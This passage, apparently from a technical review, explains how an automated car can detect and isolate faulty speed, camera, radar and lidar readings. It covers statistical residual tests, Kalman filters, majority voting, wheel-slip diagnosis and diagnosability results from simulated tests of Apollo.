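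Such calculations assume that errors stay normally distributed far from the average, which is doubtful. *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises* (2025) warns that satellite measurement errors do not follow a normal distribution, and that detectors that assume they do can perform worse in practice. Rare large errors matter most, because no reasonable threshold will remove the false alarms they cause. For example, if a passing lorry makes one camera speed in 10,000 badly wrong, the car gets 3.6 false alarms an hour.

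### Waiting for a second opinion

A persistence rule removes isolated errors by requiring several alarms in a row. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) uses one to find failing robots in a simulated team. If each test has a false-alarm probability $\alpha$, requiring $K$ consecutive alarms reduces it to roughly $\alpha^K$ and adds at least $K-1$ samples of delay. With $\alpha$ at 0.1% and $K=3$, the car would have one false alarm about every 28,000 hours. The extra delay would be 200 milliseconds, which leaves little or none of the 150–250 milliseconds that Becker and colleagues gave as the typical limit for brake components.

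Cline's team mark a robot as "suspect" after a few consecutive alarms and "faulty" only after more. The label improves only after a run of normal results. A car marked "suspect" could leave more room ahead while it waits for confirmation.

A rule that requires consecutive residuals above the threshold works poorly for an intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, because one normal reading restarts the count. A more tolerant rule raises an alarm when at least a set share of recent residuals, such as three of the last five, exceed the threshold.

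The benefit of persistence depends on errors being independent from one test to the next. Camera errors are often correlated, because the same lorry stays in view for several images. If one false alarm makes the next one 50% likely, requiring three in a row only cuts false alarms from 36 to 9 an hour.

### Adding up small disagreements

Averaging makes a small constant error easier to see, because random errors partly cancel while the constant one remains. The standard deviation of an average of $n$ independent residuals is $0.54/\sqrt{n}$ m/s. For the tyre error of 0.5 m/s to stand at five standard deviations, the software needs

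$$n = \left(\frac{5 \times 0.54}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

samples, or 2.9 seconds at ten a second. The drawback of a fixed averaging window is that its best length depends on the size of the error, which nobody knows in advance.

The cumulative-sum test does not need a fixed window. It adds up the evidence for a fault and starts again from zero whenever the evidence runs out:

1. Set two sums to zero, one for readings that are too high and one for readings that are too low.
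2. After each comparison, divide the residual by its standard deviation to get $z$.
3. Add $z - 0.5$ to the first sum and $-z - 0.5$ to the second.
4. If a sum is negative, set it back to zero.
5. If a sum exceeds a limit, here 16, raise an alarm.

When the sensors are working properly, subtracting 0.5 keeps pulling both sums back towards zero. With the tyre error, $z$ averages 0.93, so one of the sums grows by about 0.43 at each comparison and reaches the limit of 16 after about 37 comparisons. The 5 m/s fault adds 8.8 each time, so the sum exceeds the limit at the second comparison.

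The amount to subtract is about half the smallest shift that the test should find. This follows from a closely related test that Deckert and colleagues used on the F-8. They compared two hypotheses, that the residual $y$ averages zero and that it averages some fault size $m$. For a single residual with variance $P$, each sample adds

$$\lambda = \frac{m}{P}\left(\frac{m}{2} - y\right)$$

to a running total. Residuals above half the fault size push the total down towards a verdict of "failed", and smaller ones push it up towards "sound". Between the two limits, the software takes another sample. The F-8 test ends when it reaches either verdict. The cumulative-sum test never settles on "sound", which suits a car that has to keep checking.

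The table compares four rules, assuming ten comparisons a second and independent, normally distributed errors.

| Rule | False alarms | 5 m/s fault found at | Average wait for the 0.5 m/s error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual above 3.3 standard deviations | 36 per hour | first comparison | 11 seconds |
| One residual above 5.6 standard deviations | one per 1,000 hours | first comparison | 15 hours |
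| Three in a row above 3.3 standard deviations | one per 28,000 hours | third comparison | 37 hours |
| Two cumulative sums with a limit of 16 | one per 800 hours | second comparison | 4 seconds |

A car can sensibly run two of these rules together, using a single test with a high threshold to detect large faults and cumulative sums to detect small ones.

However, errors that are correlated in time lengthen the wait for a small fault. Suppose each error resembles the previous one with a correlation of $\rho$, and the resemblance fades steadily. In a long series, $n$ samples then carry only as much information as

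$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 29 independent samples become about 550, and 2.9 seconds becomes 55. Deckert's running total also assumes independence. If the software ignores the correlation, it treats repeated copies of one error as fresh evidence and raises more false alarms.

A constant error in the camera does not average out. For example, the full boot described earlier makes the camera's speed reading about 1.8 m/s too high when the car travels at 25 m/s. The cumulative sums would exceed their limit in 0.6 seconds even though the wheel sensors are working correctly. A more sensitive test therefore needs a better-calibrated reference.

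### Thresholds that change with speed and manoeuvre

The standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5 m/s cannot hold for all driving. For example, the minivan's speed errors described earlier varied less as speed rose, so the test needs a larger $\sigma_w$ in slow traffic than on a motorway. The software should suspend the test below about 3 km/h, where passive wheel sensors stop giving usable pulses.

The choice of scale can matter far more than the choice of test. Bilban and İnan (2026), in *Operating-Condition Residual Normalization*, studied the yaw rate (the rate at which a car turns) in simulated drives through five towns at four levels of road friction. They predicted the yaw rate from speed and steering, then subtracted the prediction from the sensor's reading to get a residual. The typical size of the residual was 0.0026 radians per second above 15 m/s and 0.4121 between 2 and 5 m/s, which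 is 158 times as large. A single threshold set at three standard deviations for the slower range would be 1.2 radians per second. That is 12 times the yaw rate of a car taking a bend with a 250 m radius at 25 m/s, so the test would miss almost any fault on a fast road.

To fix this, they sort fault-free residuals into groups by driving condition and store each group's mean and standard deviation. While the car is driving, the software finds the group for the current condition, subtracts its mean from the new residual and divides by its standard deviation. If a group has too few samples, the software uses the mean and standard deviation of all the data.

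Bilban and İnan scored each design by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faulty samples found. Changing the normalisation moved the score by 15 to 19 points, while changing the detection rule moved it by 0.09. Once the residuals were normalised, reducing sensitivity during manoeuvres raised the score by at most one point and nearly doubled the false alarms.

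The final monitor found 76% of all altered samples, and 94% of those altered enough to stand out from the normal errors. It wrongly flagged 0.76% of unaltered samples. At 100 samples a second, that is about 2,700 an hour, although many of them probably belong to the same few alarms. The study altered yaw rates in a simulator, so its figures do not apply to wheel speed, but the variation with speed probably does in some form.

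A designer can also calculate the threshold from a formula. In *Model-Based Sensor Fault Detection for Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2017), Lin, Chen and colleagues calculated 18 residuals from a car's sensors and fitted formulas for thresholds that adapt to the uncertainty of their vehicle models. They compared the wheel speeds with one another before using them to check anything else. In simulation, a sensor fault pushed the corresponding residuals above their thresholds.

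In an emergency stop, wheels that slip by 20% read 5 m/s too low at 25 m/s, so a threshold wide enough to allow for this slip would also miss the fault in the running example. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses a very similar residual to detect slip, comparing the speed expected from the throttle command with a speed based on lidar and inertial measurements. The car could record large residuals during hard braking as disagreements of unknown cause instead of ignoring them.

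### Comparing the same moment

Late data can also cause false alarms during braking. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the camera's speed reading is 0.3 seconds older than the wheels', the two readings differ by 1.8 m/s. This is just above the 1.77 m/s threshold, so an alarm would be raised every time the car braked this hard.

To prevent this, the software can keep the last second or so of wheel speeds and compare each camera speed with the wheel speed from the same moment. A camera speed calculated from two images is an average over the time between them, so it corresponds to the middle of that interval. The same is true of a wheel speed calculated by counting pulses over an interval. If both intervals last a tenth of a second, timestamping one speed at the end of its interval and the other at the middle causes an error of 0.3 m/s when the car's speed is changing at 6 m/s².

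### Predicting the next reading with a Kalman filter

The tests above compare two measured speeds. A Kalman filter instead compares each new reading with a prediction based on earlier readings. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a simple version that tracks only the car's speed, using wheel sensors or satellite data. The filter repeats two steps.

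1. Predict. Assume that the speed has not changed since the last reading, and increase the variance of the estimate to allow for changes that the assumption misses. A more advanced version adds the acceleration measured by an accelerometer.
2. Correct. Move the estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

$$\hat v = \hat v^- + K\,(z - \hat v^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $\hat v^-$ is the predicted speed, $z$ the new reading, $P$ the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the reading. A precise sensor has a small $R$, so $K$ is close to 1 and the estimate moves most of the way to the reading.

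The prediction error $z - \hat v^-$, called the innovation, can serve as the residual. Its variance is $P+R$, so dividing its square by $P+R$ gives a statistic for a chi-square test like the one for two speeds. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* shows that residuals from a Kalman filter are formally related to residuals calculated directly from relations between measurements.

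The test works only if the filter's variances are realistic. Cline's team adjust them on fault-free runs until the normalised squared error averages close to one. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) explains that this average can mislead if the filter has already rejected outliers. If the filter discards the most extreme 5% of sound readings, the average for the rest is about 0.76. An engineer might conclude that the variances are too large and reduce them, which would make the filter reject even more sound readings.

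A fault can also corrupt the prediction. Suppose the filter uses only wheel speeds, with $R = 0.04$ and $P = 0.01$, so $K$ is 0.2 and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.22 m/s. The car travels at a steady 25 m/s and the wheel reading drops to 20 m/s. The first residual is −5 m/s, or 22 standard deviations. If the filter accepts the reading, its estimate moves to 24 m/s, and the next two residuals are −4 and −3.2 m/s. After ten readings, which take one second, the estimate is 20.5 m/s and the residual is about −0.5 m/s, within the normal range.

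Rejecting readings that fail the test prevents this for a sudden fault but not for a slow one. If the wheel reading drifts by 0.05 m/s every second, the filter follows it with a constant residual of 0.025 m/s, a ninth of a standard deviation. After 100 seconds the reading is wrong by 5 m/s, but the residual is still too small to trigger an alarm.

A filter that leaves out the sensor under test gives better protection. It can predict the speed from an accelerometer and correct that prediction with radar, camera or satellite speeds. The software then compares the wheel speed with the result. When those outside sources are unavailable, as satellites are in a tunnel, the variance of the prediction grows. Cline's filter stops declaring new faults once its variance passes a limit. This rule is sensible for a car too, provided the car records that the check is off.

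The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends tracking a moving average of each sensor's normalised squared error to detect slow degradation. It describes two ways to handle a sensor that starts to perform badly. The filter can increase the sensor's variance to give it less weight, as it might for a camera in heavy rain. If the error looks like a constant bias or a wrong scale, the filter can instead estimate that bias or scale as an additional unknown. A car could learn its true tyre radius this way, but the same method can also mask a developing fault.

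### An early prototype with a camera

*Vision Augmented State Estimation with Fault Tolerance* (Chandail, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, combined several of these rules. The simulated car had a satellite receiver to measure position, an inertial unit to measure orientation, and a camera to estimate speed through visual odometry. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems, combined these measurements with a model of the car's motion. The car had no wheel sensors, so the camera's speed could only be checked against the filter's prediction.

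A program first checked each reading for error codes, late messages, impossible values and sudden jumps. It multiplied the variance of degraded readings by two to four and that of unusable readings by 10,000, and the filter ignored the unusable ones. After 20 unusable messages in a row, the system requested that the sensor be turned off. When a message was late, the program repeated the last good one with a larger variance. Repeating a message keeps a filter running, but in a cross-check it would produce a frozen value, which the check is meant to detect.

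The filter then rejected any reading whose residual exceeded twice the variance of the measurement. The usual limit is a multiple of the standard deviation. For the yaw rate, the default variance was 0.1, so the limit was 0.2, which is less than one standard deviation (0.32). If the filter applied the limit as written, it would reject more than half of all sound yaw-rate readings.

Chandail added between 10 and 60 faults to every 100 observations and ran most of the tests at least 16 times. The checks reduced the average error in the estimates by 2.3 percentage points for implausible satellite data and by 1.4 for corrupted images. They caught 92% of the implausible inertial readings. Small jumps near the threshold were the hardest to detect. He described the improvements as significant in some cases and insignificant in others. One possible reason he gave is the leak described above, because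 the filter's confidence in its predictions did not change after it accepted faulty data.

### Learned detectors

Many recent detectors use neural networks, but most still need a threshold. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of simulated jet engines, trains a network to reproduce normal sensor data. The detector raises an alarm when the reproduction error exceeds its average on the training data by, for example, 2.5 standard deviations. The network replaces the formula for the expected reading, but the designer still has to choose a threshold that trades false alarms against missed faults.

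Learning seems most useful for improving the prediction. Bilban and İnan added a learned correction to their vehicle model and tested it in towns not used in training. The correction raised the score in the worst driving condition by 14.4 points but barely changed overall accuracy. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) uses a network to correct a Kalman filter while keeping its variances consistent, so that the chi-square test remains valid. The filter was tested in simulation on faults of 9 to 11 standard deviations. The fault in the running example is of that size, and a plain chi-square test detects it immediately.

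*Uncertainty-Aware Velocity Correction for Proprioceptive Vehicle Localization using Evidential Mamba* (2026) estimates the car's speed with a network that corrects the wheel-derived speed and reports how uncertain it is. The network was more accurate than the other tested methods that used the car's built-in sensors, although a dedicated optical speed sensor remained the practical upper limit on accuracy for navigation without satellites. Because the network uses data from the car's own sensors, its output is not an independent check on them.

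Reported uncertainty is useful only if it grows when the error does. In *ALIVE-LIO* (2026), a network that estimates speed from inertial data became less reliable as the vehicle turned faster, and its reported uncertainty rose too. But the turn rate at which it became unreliable depended on the speed and the type of motion, so no single turn-rate threshold could mark that point.

False alarms remain a weakness. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a learned system on groups of 20 operating points. When a faulty group triggered an alarm, the system identified the right sensor 96.7% of the time, but it also diagnosed a fault in 6.7% of healthy groups. At that rate, a car with healthy sensors that ran the diagnosis once a minute would get about four false alarms an hour. That may be tolerable for planning a workshop visit, but it is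 too many for deciding whether to stop on a motorway.

Published scores also need checking. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026), a comparison of attack detectors for vehicle data networks, tried to reproduce one earlier method and found that two counts in that method's results table seemed to be swapped. The corrected scores differed substantially from the published ones.

For a single speed residual, the chi-square and cumulative-sum tests are a better starting point than learned detectors. An engineer can calculate their false-alarm rates from measured errors and see why an alarm occurred. Learned detectors may also depend on comparisons between speed readings for their training data. *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (2026) trains a network on radar data from a rail wagon, which requires a trustworthy speed for each frame. It removes frames in which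 the wheels slipped by comparing the speeds of two axles with each other and with satellite and optical measurements.

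## Working out which sensor is at fault

If the wheel sensors report 20 m/s and the radar reports 25.1 m/s, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which. The wheel reading may be too low, the radar reading too high, or both may be off. Identifying the faulty sensor, which engineers call fault isolation, takes more evidence.

A third estimate often provides it. Suppose the camera gives 24.6 m/s. The software can now compare three pairs, here using the 3.0 m/s threshold calculated earlier:

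| Pair | Readings (m/s) | Difference (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and radar | 20.0 and 25.1 | 5.1 | disagree |
| Wheels and camera | 20.0 and 24.6 | 4.6 | disagree |
| Radar and camera | 25.1 and 24.6 | 0.5 | agree |

Both disagreements involve the wheels, and the radar and camera agree. If only one estimate is wrong, it must be the wheel-derived speed. Each single fault produces its own pattern:

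| Wrong estimate | Wheels and radar | Wheels and camera | Radar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| Wheels | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Radar | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Camera | agree | disagree | disagree |

Sometimes the results match none of these rows. If the wheels read 22.0 m/s, they differ from the radar by 3.1 m/s and from the camera by 2.6 m/s, so only one pair disagrees. This happens when an error is close to the threshold, and the software should take more readings before it identifies a sensor as faulty.

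A car can also respond to a disagreement between sensors without working out which one is at fault. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* makes an emergency stop if too many recent samples show a large mismatch between its speed sources. That may suit a racetrack, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous, so it helps to know which sensor has failed.

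### When two estimates are wrong

The table of patterns assumes that no more than one estimate is wrong. Suppose the wheels read 20 m/s because of a fault, the camera reads 30 m/s because of an error in its distance scale, and the radar correctly reads 25.1 m/s. All three pairs disagree, so at least two estimates are wrong, but the pattern doesn't show which one is right.

Two matching errors are more dangerous. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its wheel sensors are working. A dense queue of oncoming traffic, moving at 5 m/s, fills the camera's view and produces most of the radar echoes. If the software treats those vehicles as stationary, the camera and radar estimates are both near 25 m/s. The three readings are the same as in the first table, so the software wrongly identifies the wheel sensors as faulty. The traffic is a common cause, meaning one event or shared component that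 makes several sensors wrong together.

An experiment with a small wheeled robot shows another reason not to simply blame the estimate that differs. The robot made three estimates of its position, from its wheel sensors, from a stereo camera and from the speeds its software had commanded. The experimenters first drove it without faults and set the thresholds at five times the largest differences they saw. They then altered the right wheel so it travelled further than the left.

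The robot curved left although it was commanded to drive straight. The wheel sensors still registered the commanded motion, so the positions calculated from the commands and the wheel sensors agreed, and the camera's position differed from both. A majority vote would have rejected the camera, the only one to register the turn. The robot's software instead looked up this pattern in a table of causes, which listed it as a wheel fault. The software would have diagnosed a sensor fault if the wheel sensors had differed from the other two, or a motor fault if the commands had.

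This worked because the experimenters assumed the camera had no fault. They tested only the altered wheel, not a faulty sensor or motor. Position errors also accumulate as a robot travels, so the differences will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. Comparing speeds instead of positions avoids that problem.

### Voting, middle values and weights

Software that receives three speeds also has to decide which speed to use. Three common rules give different answers for the same readings of 20, 25.1 and 24.6 m/s:

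| Rule | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, averaging the readings that agree | 24.9 m/s | most sensors are right |
| Middle value | 24.6 m/s | no two sensors are wrong in the same direction |
| Average weighted by usual accuracy | 22.7 m/s | each sensor is as accurate as usual |

Majority voting greatly reduces the risk on a short trip if faults are independent. If each sensor works throughout the trip with probability $R$, at least two of three work with probability

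$$R_3 = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

If each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing the majority is about three in a million. But three sensors have more chances to fail than one. *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of university course notes, shows that without repairs, a system of three lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit, because a second failure removes the majority. If each sensor lasts 1,000 hours on average, the three keep their majority for an average of about 833 hours. The notes also show that voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit when $R$, the reliability of each unit, is below one half.

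Whether sensors fail independently matters as much as how many there are. Two sensors that give the same wrong reading will outvote a correct one, as has happened on an aircraft.

Taking the middle value needs no threshold and always gives an answer. If the wheel reading drops to zero, a plain average of the three falls to 16.6 m/s, while the middle value stays at 24.6 m/s. It can also tolerate two errors in opposite directions. If the wheels read 20 m/s, the radar 25.1 m/s and the camera 30 m/s, the middle value is the radar's, which is correct. However, this method does not identify the faulty sensor, so finding out what to repair still requires the pairwise comparisons.

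Weighting by accuracy works well for small random errors but badly for faults. The usual method gives each sensor a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its error. With standard deviations of 0.2 m/s for the wheel sensors and the radar and 0.5 m/s for the camera, the weights are 25, 25 and 4. The faulty wheel sensors then count for about six times as much as the working camera, because they are normally more accurate. Once the software has traced the fault to the wheel sensors, it can reduce their weight or exclude them, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* suggests for sensors generally. Without them, the weighted average is 25.0 m/s.

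### Wheel slip or a broken sensor

The speed calculated from the wheels can be clearly wrong even when the sensors are working, for example when the tyres slip on ice. Slipping may only require waiting until the tyres grip again, whereas a broken sensor will probably need repair. The software can use several clues to tell slipping tyres from a broken sensor.

Comparing the speeds of the four wheels can help identify a faulty wheel-speed sensor. A trouble-code table on Workshop Manuals gives two rules for a car's anti-lock brakes. The control unit reports a bad signal if the car has pulled away and exceeded 12 km/h while one front wheel still reads about 2 km/h. It also reports one if the car is above 40 km/h and the unit measures no speed at a wheel within 20 milliseconds. In either case, it switches off the anti-lock function and turns on the warning light.

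The second rule is easier to understand from the torque on the wheel:

$$J\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = T_d - T_b - r_w F$$

Here $J$ is the wheel's moment of inertia, $\omega$ its angular speed, $T_d$ the torque from the engine or motor, $T_b$ the torque from the brakes, $r_w$ the wheel radius and $F$ the forward force of the road on the tyre. A wheel with a radius of 0.32 m and a moment of inertia of 1 kg m² could stop from 40 km/h in 20 milliseconds only if the brakes applied about 1,700 N m more torque than the road supplies in the other direction, starting from the first millisecond. Hydraulic pressure takes time to build up, so a lost signal is a much more likely explanation.

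The torque on the wheels also limits which way they can slip, because only braking makes them turn too slowly for the car's speed. If the example car is holding a steady 25 m/s with its brakes off, slip cannot explain a wheel-speed reading of 20 m/s, though it can during an emergency stop. On ice the software must also allow for engine braking, which can slow the driven wheels even with the brakes off.

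Wheel acceleration and the duration of a mismatch between sensors can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a spinning wheel. The patent *Circuit for Detecting Defects in Wheel Sensors* addresses the case where one wheel's sensor shows a high speed while another's shows almost none. If the wheels have not accelerated unusually fast, the circuit switches off anti-lock and traction control at once, because a car that has gathered speed normally should not have a stationary wheel. If a wheel has accelerated very rapidly, it may be spinning, so the circuit starts a timer and switches the controls off only if the mismatch lasts. Another patent, *Error Recognition Process for Sensors of Speed of Rotation* (2002), compares each wheel speed with a smoothed version of itself. When a signal disappears, the smoothed value lags behind, so the two values differ.

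According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, how long a detector watches before deciding should depend on whether a fault is permanent, intermittent or transient. Duration alone can mislead, because a wheel can spin on ice for as long as the motor drives it, and a loose connector can cause an error that disappears within a second.

*Detection and Compensation of Wheel Speed Sensor Failure*, a patent application, proposes using an electric car's motor speed in place of a faulty wheel sensor. Motor speed can also help identify the fault, because gears connect the motor to the driven wheels but measuring its speed does not depend on the wheels' toothed rings. If the motor speed corresponds to 25 m/s and the wheel sensors read 20 m/s, the sensors are probably at fault. If both correspond to 20 m/s while the radar and camera give 25 m/s, the wheels really are turning too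 slowly, and slip or a wrong tyre radius is more likely. If one motor drives two wheels through a differential, its speed gives only their average.

### Methods that use only the car's own motion sensors

Older work on isolating faults often used only sensors that measure the car itself. Lin and colleagues, for example, use 18 residuals, which work like a larger version of the three-pair table. Their software estimates the yaw rate, sideways acceleration and steering-wheel angle with vehicle models, and the speed and forward acceleration with a Kalman filter. It compares different combinations of these estimates with the sensor readings, so a fault raises some residuals and leaves others unchanged.

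*Sensor Fault Detection and Signal Restoration in Intelligent Vehicles* (2019), from the Korea Railroad Research Institute, describes a method that also replaces the faulty signal. The test vehicle had four wheel speed sensors, a steering-angle sensor and a gyroscope.

1. Use the steering angle to convert each wheel speed into the speed of the vehicle's centre. This allows for outer wheels travelling further in a bend.
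2. Pick the two centre speeds that are closest together and average them.
3. Convert the average back into an expected speed for each wheel and compare it with the measured speed.
4. Repeat the calculation with the gyroscope's turn rate instead of the steering angle.

If both versions show a large difference, a wheel sensor is faulty, and the size of the difference at each wheel shows which one. If only the steering version does, the steering-angle sensor is faulty, and if only the gyroscope version does, the gyroscope is. The software then replaces the faulty reading with the calculated one.

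The researchers tested this on data recorded as the vehicle drove itself around a 235 m loop. They set one rear wheel's speed signal to zero for a minute, and the calculated replacement stayed within 0.05 m/s of the true signal. The vehicle stayed within its permitted path error, which was 15 cm on straights, but exceeded it when the replacement was not used.

The threshold may have been too tight for general use. The published limit is 0.025, presumably in m/s, but the centre speeds differed by up to 0.1 m/s in normal driving. If two of them differ by that much, at least one must be 0.05 m/s or more from any reference speed, which would cause a false alarm.

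A larger weakness is that the method assumes only one sensor fails at a time. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, both rear wheels slip and their sensors read exactly 20.0 m/s, and the front sensors read 25.0 and 25.1. The rear readings are closest to each other, so the method takes 20 m/s as its reference and flags the front sensors as faulty. If all four sensors read 20 m/s, it detects no fault.

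Using the average of all the sensors as the reference has a different drawback, because the faulty sensor changes the average. Pous, Gruyer and Gingras, in *Fault Detection Architecture for Proprioceptive Sensors based on a Multi Model Approach*, worked out the size of this effect in 2015. With $N$ sensors, an error $\Delta$ in one of them appears as

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,\Delta \quad\text{in its own residual, and}\quad -\frac{1}{N}\,\Delta \quad\text{in each of the others.}$$

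If one of four wheels reads 5 m/s too low, its residual from the four-wheel average is −3.75 m/s, and the other three have residuals of +1.25 m/s although their sensors are working. Leaving the suspect wheel out of the average changes the residuals to −5 m/s and zero. In simulations, a fault in one wheel sensor looked like a turn, so the method could not detect it while the car stayed in a real bend.

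Pous and colleagues also warn that a missing tooth on the sensor ring and a flat tyre produce mathematically the same error. Both multiply the reading by a constant, but a missing tooth lowers it, while a flat tyre raises it, as a worn one does. An oversized tyre would match the missing tooth better. Even then, a system could tell them apart from the pulses, because a missing tooth leaves one double-length gap in every turn of the wheel.

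### How many faults a set of tests can identify

As sensors and comparisons multiply, it becomes hard to see which combinations of faults the software can distinguish. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers whose processors test one another. A system is $\kappa$-diagnosable if its test results always identify every faulty part, provided that no more than $\kappa$ parts are faulty. With $n$ parts,

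$$\kappa \le \frac{n-1}{2}$$

Two speed estimates therefore cannot guarantee that any fault is identified, but three can guarantee one and five can guarantee two. Four can still guarantee only one, because they could split into two pairs. The guarantee also requires at least $\kappa$ other parts to test each part, and a further condition rules out groups that mostly test one another.

The monitoring program PerSyS checked Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. It compared the objects found by the camera, lidar and radar with one another and with the combined result. With these four outputs, it could identify one fault. Adding tests between successive moments let it identify two, but a sensor that is wrong at both moments counts as two faults.

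The main test recreated a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned lorry. The researchers ran each version of the scene ten times, five with the lorry and five without. Apollo failed to detect the lorry in 14 of the 20 runs that included it, and the car crashed in all 14.

| Conditions | Serious alarms before a crash | Serious alarms with no crash imminent | Average time from alarm to impact |
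|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 100% | 0% | 4.17 s |
| Night | 99.42% | 0.58% | 3.65 s |
| Rain and fog | 91.53% | 8.47% | 4.04 s |
| Traffic | 94.96% | 5.04% | 4.11 s |

The researchers concluded that acting on the alarms would have prevented nearly all the crashes. However, the two percentages add up to 100 in every row, so they seem to measure the share of alarms that were justified, not the share of crashes PerSyS would have caught. Less serious false alarms were much more common, at 67.67% in traffic, mostly because the camera missed objects on pavements or in other lanes.

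In a second test, closer to the speed problem, the researchers corrupted the satellite position for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. PerSyS detected every fault, but it correctly identified the faulty parts only 46.43% of the time, and never when it used data from a single moment. The false position had also corrupted the car's combined position estimate, so two parts were wrong, and the system was guaranteed to identify only one. A speed check has the same problem if it treats a combined speed estimate as an independent measurement when that estimate was calculated partly from wheel data.

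The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies 18 tests to a similar Apollo system. If a test always fails when anything it covers is faulty, the system is guaranteed to identify up to five faults. If a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, as when two sensors make the same mistake, the guaranteed number drops to three. If a test may pass whenever there is a fault, the number drops to zero. Speed comparisons belong in this last group because an error below the threshold passes the test, unless the designer chooses to ignore such small faults.

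A probabilistic method avoids the need for such strict guarantees. It learns how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most likely set of faults. The researchers compared this with simpler rules in simulation:

| Method | Correct diagnoses overall | Correct diagnoses of the underlying modules |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely set of faults | 93.30% | 83.03% |
| Fixed order of trust | 92.39% | 85.61% |
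| Smallest set of faults that explains the results | 91.06% | 83.18% |
| Blame everything in a failed test | 84.85% | 72.12% |

The fixed order ranked radar as most reliable, followed by the combined result, lidar and the camera. It came within one percentage point of the probabilistic method overall and did better at identifying the faulty module. With only 165 test samples, such small differences are weak evidence for the more complex method. The simpler rules were also better at detecting that something was wrong, at 89.09% against 76.67%, because the probabilistic method sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A car could use a simple rule to detect a fault and the probabilities to isolate it.

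In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by members of the same group, estimates how much a fault matters. The method constructs an alternative scene that could also be true and calculates how much more dangerous the car's planned path would be in that scene. A 5 m/s speed error would matter little on an empty straight road but a great deal behind a stationary lorry.

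### Changing speed to separate the possibilities

Some faults produce identical readings until the car's motion changes. If a speed sensor reads 20 m/s while the car travels at a steady 25 m/s, it could be stuck at 20 m/s, always 20% low or always 5 m/s low. If the car slows to 20 m/s, these faults give readings of 20, 16 and 15 m/s respectively.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automatically choose manoeuvres that help identify a fault. The software predicts the test results for each possible fault and action, then favours actions whose predicted results differ most from one fault to another. It also penalises actions that take the vehicle far from its planned path. In a demonstration, a space robot turned to get more informative camera views and isolated faults caused by sensor damage,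 moving scenes and poor images. The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

A car has less freedom to experiment, because braking just to diagnose a fault could endanger the vehicle behind. But cars change speed often in ordinary driving, and the software can compare the explanations each time.

### Which reading deserves more trust

Cameras and radar can fail too, so there is generally no good reason to assume that the wheel sensors are at fault when outside evidence contradicts them. Han and colleagues cite the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which made a hard landing in June 2025 after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes.

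Any preference for trusting one sensor over another should be based on known failure rates and current conditions. Suppose the wheel speed reading is wrong by about 5 m/s in one comparison in 100,000, and the camera's speed estimate is wrong by that much in one in 10,000. If the two disagree by about 5 m/s and there is no other evidence, the camera is ten times as likely to be wrong.

A radar reading that agrees with the camera can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the radar also has an error of this size once in 10,000 comparisons, independently of the camera. The chance that both are wrong is then one in 100 million, so a wheel error is at least 1,000 times as likely. But if dense traffic makes the radar and camera wrong together once in 10,000 comparisons, the odds are again ten to one that the wheels are right.

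A sensor's reliability can therefore change within one trip. The software should trust the camera less at a bright tunnel exit and the wheel sensors less during hard braking on snow. The 2022 simulations used a fixed order of trust, which cannot adjust to these conditions. An order chosen for identifying obstacles also might not suit measuring speed.

Reliable failure rates for this calculation are hard to obtain. Becker and his co-authors give none in their braking study, and simulations contain only the faults someone programmed into them. A manufacturer could estimate the rates from its own fleet by recording each disagreement, the weather and traffic at the time, and the results of a later inspection.

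## Checking cameras, lidars and radars against one another

Cameras, lidars and radars detect vehicles, people and kerbs, as well as checking the car's speed. A faulty one can miss or misplace an object while the wheel-derived speed stays correct. The sensors' raw data are too different to compare directly, so the software must first convert them into something comparable, such as the positions of the objects each sensor detects.

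### Five classes of fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Davide Possenti and three colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano, sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin. The paper counts fog and glare as faults, although neither means that the sensor is broken.

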